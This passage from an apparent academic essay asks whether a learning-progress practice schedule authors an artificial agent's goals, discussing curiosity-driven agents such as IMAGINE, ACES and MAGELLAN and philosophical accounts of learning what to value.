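| Right joystick | 0.4% | 11% | 18% | 17% |

Each condition had 100 runs with the simulated arm, at least 20 in Minecraft and at least six on the robot.

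Agents that practised only with the toy never moved it, and the same was true of the cart. Agents that spent time on simpler objects often did better, though nobody had told them those objects would be useful. This is good evidence that what an agent practises affects which goals it can achieve later.

The evidence that *learning progress* is needed for this is weaker, because agents that chose objects at random also found many of the stepping stones. The simulated arm's surroundings included eight objects it could not move and two that moved on their own. When the researchers removed these distractors, random choice worked about as well as learning progress, so much of the sampler's advantage there came from avoiding useless practice. In Minecraft, agents trained with learning progress explored more than those that chose at random. But when asked to move the cart to particular positions,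 they had a median success rate of 11%, compared with 9% for random choice, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Results also varied a lot between runs of the same method. With learning progress, the simulated arm reached none of the toy's positions in at least a quarter of runs, at least 16% of them in another quarter, and up to about 60% in the best runs. Two of the Minecraft agents found the cart after about 14,000 and 26,000 of their 40,000 episodes, so the second had much less time left to learn to use it.

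All these agents had goals for the toy or the cart from the start. The schedule affected whether they could achieve those goals, but it added none to the goal space. Some other agents form new goals as a result of what they have done.

### When practice produces new goals

IMAGINE, the agent in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), starts without meaningful goals. It acts in a simulated playground with animals, plants and furniture. After each episode, a program acting as a caregiver describes what the agent has achieved, such as "grasp red lion", and each new description becomes a goal.

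The agent then combines these descriptions into further goals, so what it has done affects which goals it can set itself next. If it has heard both "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. If it has also heard "grasp green tree", it can form the goal "grow green tree". An agent that has never grown anything has not heard the word "grow", so it cannot form this goal yet.

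The new goals also changed what the agents learned. The caregiver never told them that plants could grow. Either food or water makes an animal grow, and at first the agents were equally likely to bring plants either one. After they began setting themselves plant-growing goals, they gradually learned to bring water more often. On test goals that the caregiver never described, agents that imagined goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents that did not. More than half the imagined goals were impossible, such as growing a lamp.

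IMAGINE chooses goals at random rather than by learning progress, drawing half from those it has heard and half from those it has imagined. The effect of practice order fades because the agents eventually heard every description the caregiver could give. IMAGINE forms new goals from the descriptions it has collected, so two agents with the same collection can imagine the same goals, whatever order they heard them in. Early practice could have a more lasting effect if the caregiver left before the agent had heard everything. Colas and colleagues tested agents whose caregiver was present only for the first 10% of episodes and found that imagining goals still helped, but they did not test whether different early experiences led to different goals.

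ACES uses goals it has already generated to make new ones. The system, described in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023), uses a language model to write Python puzzles and keeps an archive of puzzles sorted by the programming skills they need. In each round, it picks a target combination of skills at random and shows the language model three puzzles from nearby combinations, preferring hard ones. The language model writes new puzzles, and a solver tries each one 50 times. If the solver succeeds at least once, the puzzle goes into the archive and can serve as an example for later ones.

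An early accident can influence many later puzzles. In preliminary tests, the language model sometimes wrote a simple puzzle but described it as needing a rare combination of skills. The system filed the puzzle under that combination and used it too often as an example, which spread the misleading descriptions. Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having the system describe each puzzle separately, without reference to the skills it was supposed to need.

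The solver in ACES does not learn, so the system has no learning progress to follow. The researchers suggest a version in which an agent would generate the problems that offer it the most progress and then train on them. More recent systems come closer to this. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes a method by Sundaram and colleagues that rewards generating tasks according to how much a student model learns. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a method that trains a copy of the solver on a group of new problems, then tests the copy on reference problems.

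In a loop like this, progress can change what the generator produces as well as which existing goal comes next. This weakens one premise of the argument against authorship, that the goal space is given. But someone still has to decide what counts as progress. For example, *CompassPlay* trains models on coding problems and evaluates new problems by whether they help with a fixed external set of reference problems.

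In HERAKLES, Carta and colleagues combine a learning-progress sampler, MAGELLAN, with a growing set of options. Goals the agent has mastered become skills that it can use as subgoals for harder ones. By choosing which goals the agent practices, MAGELLAN influences which subgoals become available and when, although the overall goals are still given.

The histories of the island agents in *Is this machine playing?* also affected what they could do. Of the 13 agents, eight recorded climbing the Spire, and all but Agent 12 recorded a way of moving while jumping. Agent 12 spent most of its time drawing on the ground. It may have kept drawing because it could not climb, or it may never have learned to climb because it was drawing.

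### Influence without authorship

These examples show that the schedule can affect an agent's later goals, but many things affect a person's goals without authoring them. A girl who grows up beside a lake that freezes every winter may skate well enough at twelve to aim for the national team, a goal she would probably never have had in a warmer town. A broken wrist may rule out a career as a violinist and lead someone to become a composer.

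If influence were enough for authorship, other parts of these agents would be authors too. In the experiments by Forestier and colleagues, the agent tries new movements by varying old ones. One rule keeps the first part of the movement unchanged until the object starts to move, so the arm still picks up the stick and only what it does next varies. When the agent varied the whole movement instead, the median share of stick positions reached fell to 13%. With the rule in place, it was 36% even when the agent chose objects at random. In this case the rule mattered more than the use of learning progress, but it would be odd to call it an author of the agent's goals.

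One reply is that people choose to practice but have no control over the weather. A goal that grows out of someone's own practice does seem more her own than one that results from the climate. This is a good reason to credit the *agent* with some of its later goals, as van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do, but a weaker reason to credit the sampler. In the two-skill example, which further goal became open depended on chance. In the tool experiments, the physical set-up largely determined the order, since the arm cannot move the toy without first picking up the stick.

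We would have more reason to credit the sampler if it selected skills *because* of what they made possible. A mother who teaches her son to read so that he can choose from many careers has a better claim to a share in his later goals than the winter has in the skater's. But a learning-progress sampler does not select skills for what they will make possible later. The humanoid robot usually started to make progress with the left joystick before the right one because the left was easier to reach, so the sampler favoured the left joystick first, even though it controls nothing. Practising with it helped the robot reach the right joystick, but the sampler would have favoured it just as much if it had not helped.

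The downstream potential that Pappalardo and colleagues added to the sampler accounts for what a skill may lead to, but only for targets the researchers had chosen.

### Learning what to value

Practice can also change what someone cares about. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard asks how people come to value things they do not yet appreciate. One example is a student who takes a music class in order to learn to love classical music. She cannot yet fully see what is good about a symphony, but she has some idea that there is more in the music than she can hear. Callard calls reasons like this student's *proleptic*. They are based partly on something the student can already appreciate and partly on a value she expects to understand better later.

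Getting better could be part of such a reason. The student might keep listening because she enjoys recognising more of the instruments each week, until she comes to love the music itself. A progress-based schedule could support this or hinder it. If she stops improving for a month, the sampler will switch to something else, while she may keep listening because she thinks she is still missing something.

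In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram gives experience a more direct role. He argues that people learn from experience what matters, much as they learn general facts from particular cases. Someone who has enjoyed several long walks alone may conclude that solitude is good for her and start to look for it elsewhere. Pleasure and disappointment serve as evidence in this reasoning. Practice can therefore teach her which goals are worth having, as well as how to achieve them.

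On either account, the order of practice could help someone author a goal. Suppose the pianist's app keeps selecting B-flat minor until she begins to love its sound and decides to learn Chopin's second sonata, which is in that key. If the app had selected another scale, she might never have had this goal. The goal is still hers, because she found something worth pursuing in what the app had her practice.

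An artificial agent could do something similar only if it stored a view of what is worthwhile and could revise that view from experience. But the four samplers store only how well past attempts went and, in MAGELLAN's case, a predictor trained on those results.

MAGELLAN's predictor comes closest to what Millgram describes, because it generalises from goals the agent has tried to similar ones. But it learns only which goals the agent can achieve, so the agent would have no way to record that a goal such as growing lions had turned out to be pointless.

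Like pleasure, learning progress comes from experience and affects what the agent does next. But it disappears once the agent has mastered a goal, whereas a pianist may enjoy a piece most after mastering it. An agent that generalised from its progress could learn which kinds of goal are still learnable, but not which are worth having once learned.

Many reinforcement-learning agents also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. In CURIOUS, that reward depends on achieving the current goal, so the value function helps the agent pursue the goal but does not assess whether the goal is worth pursuing.

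The island agents are better candidates, because they can write anything in their notes and use it in later sessions. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed, then tried again from a higher spot and succeeded. Notes could also contain value judgements. After losing the ring in the ocean, the same agent proposed to do something "achievable and meaningful" and built a heart in memory of the ring.

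This remark does not show that practice taught the agent what to value, since the language model could have produced it from its training. The researchers edited the notes to test what the agents had learned to do, and could do the same to test what the agents had learned to value. If an agent had recorded an activity as dull and then avoided it, they could delete the note and see whether the agent took up the activity again.
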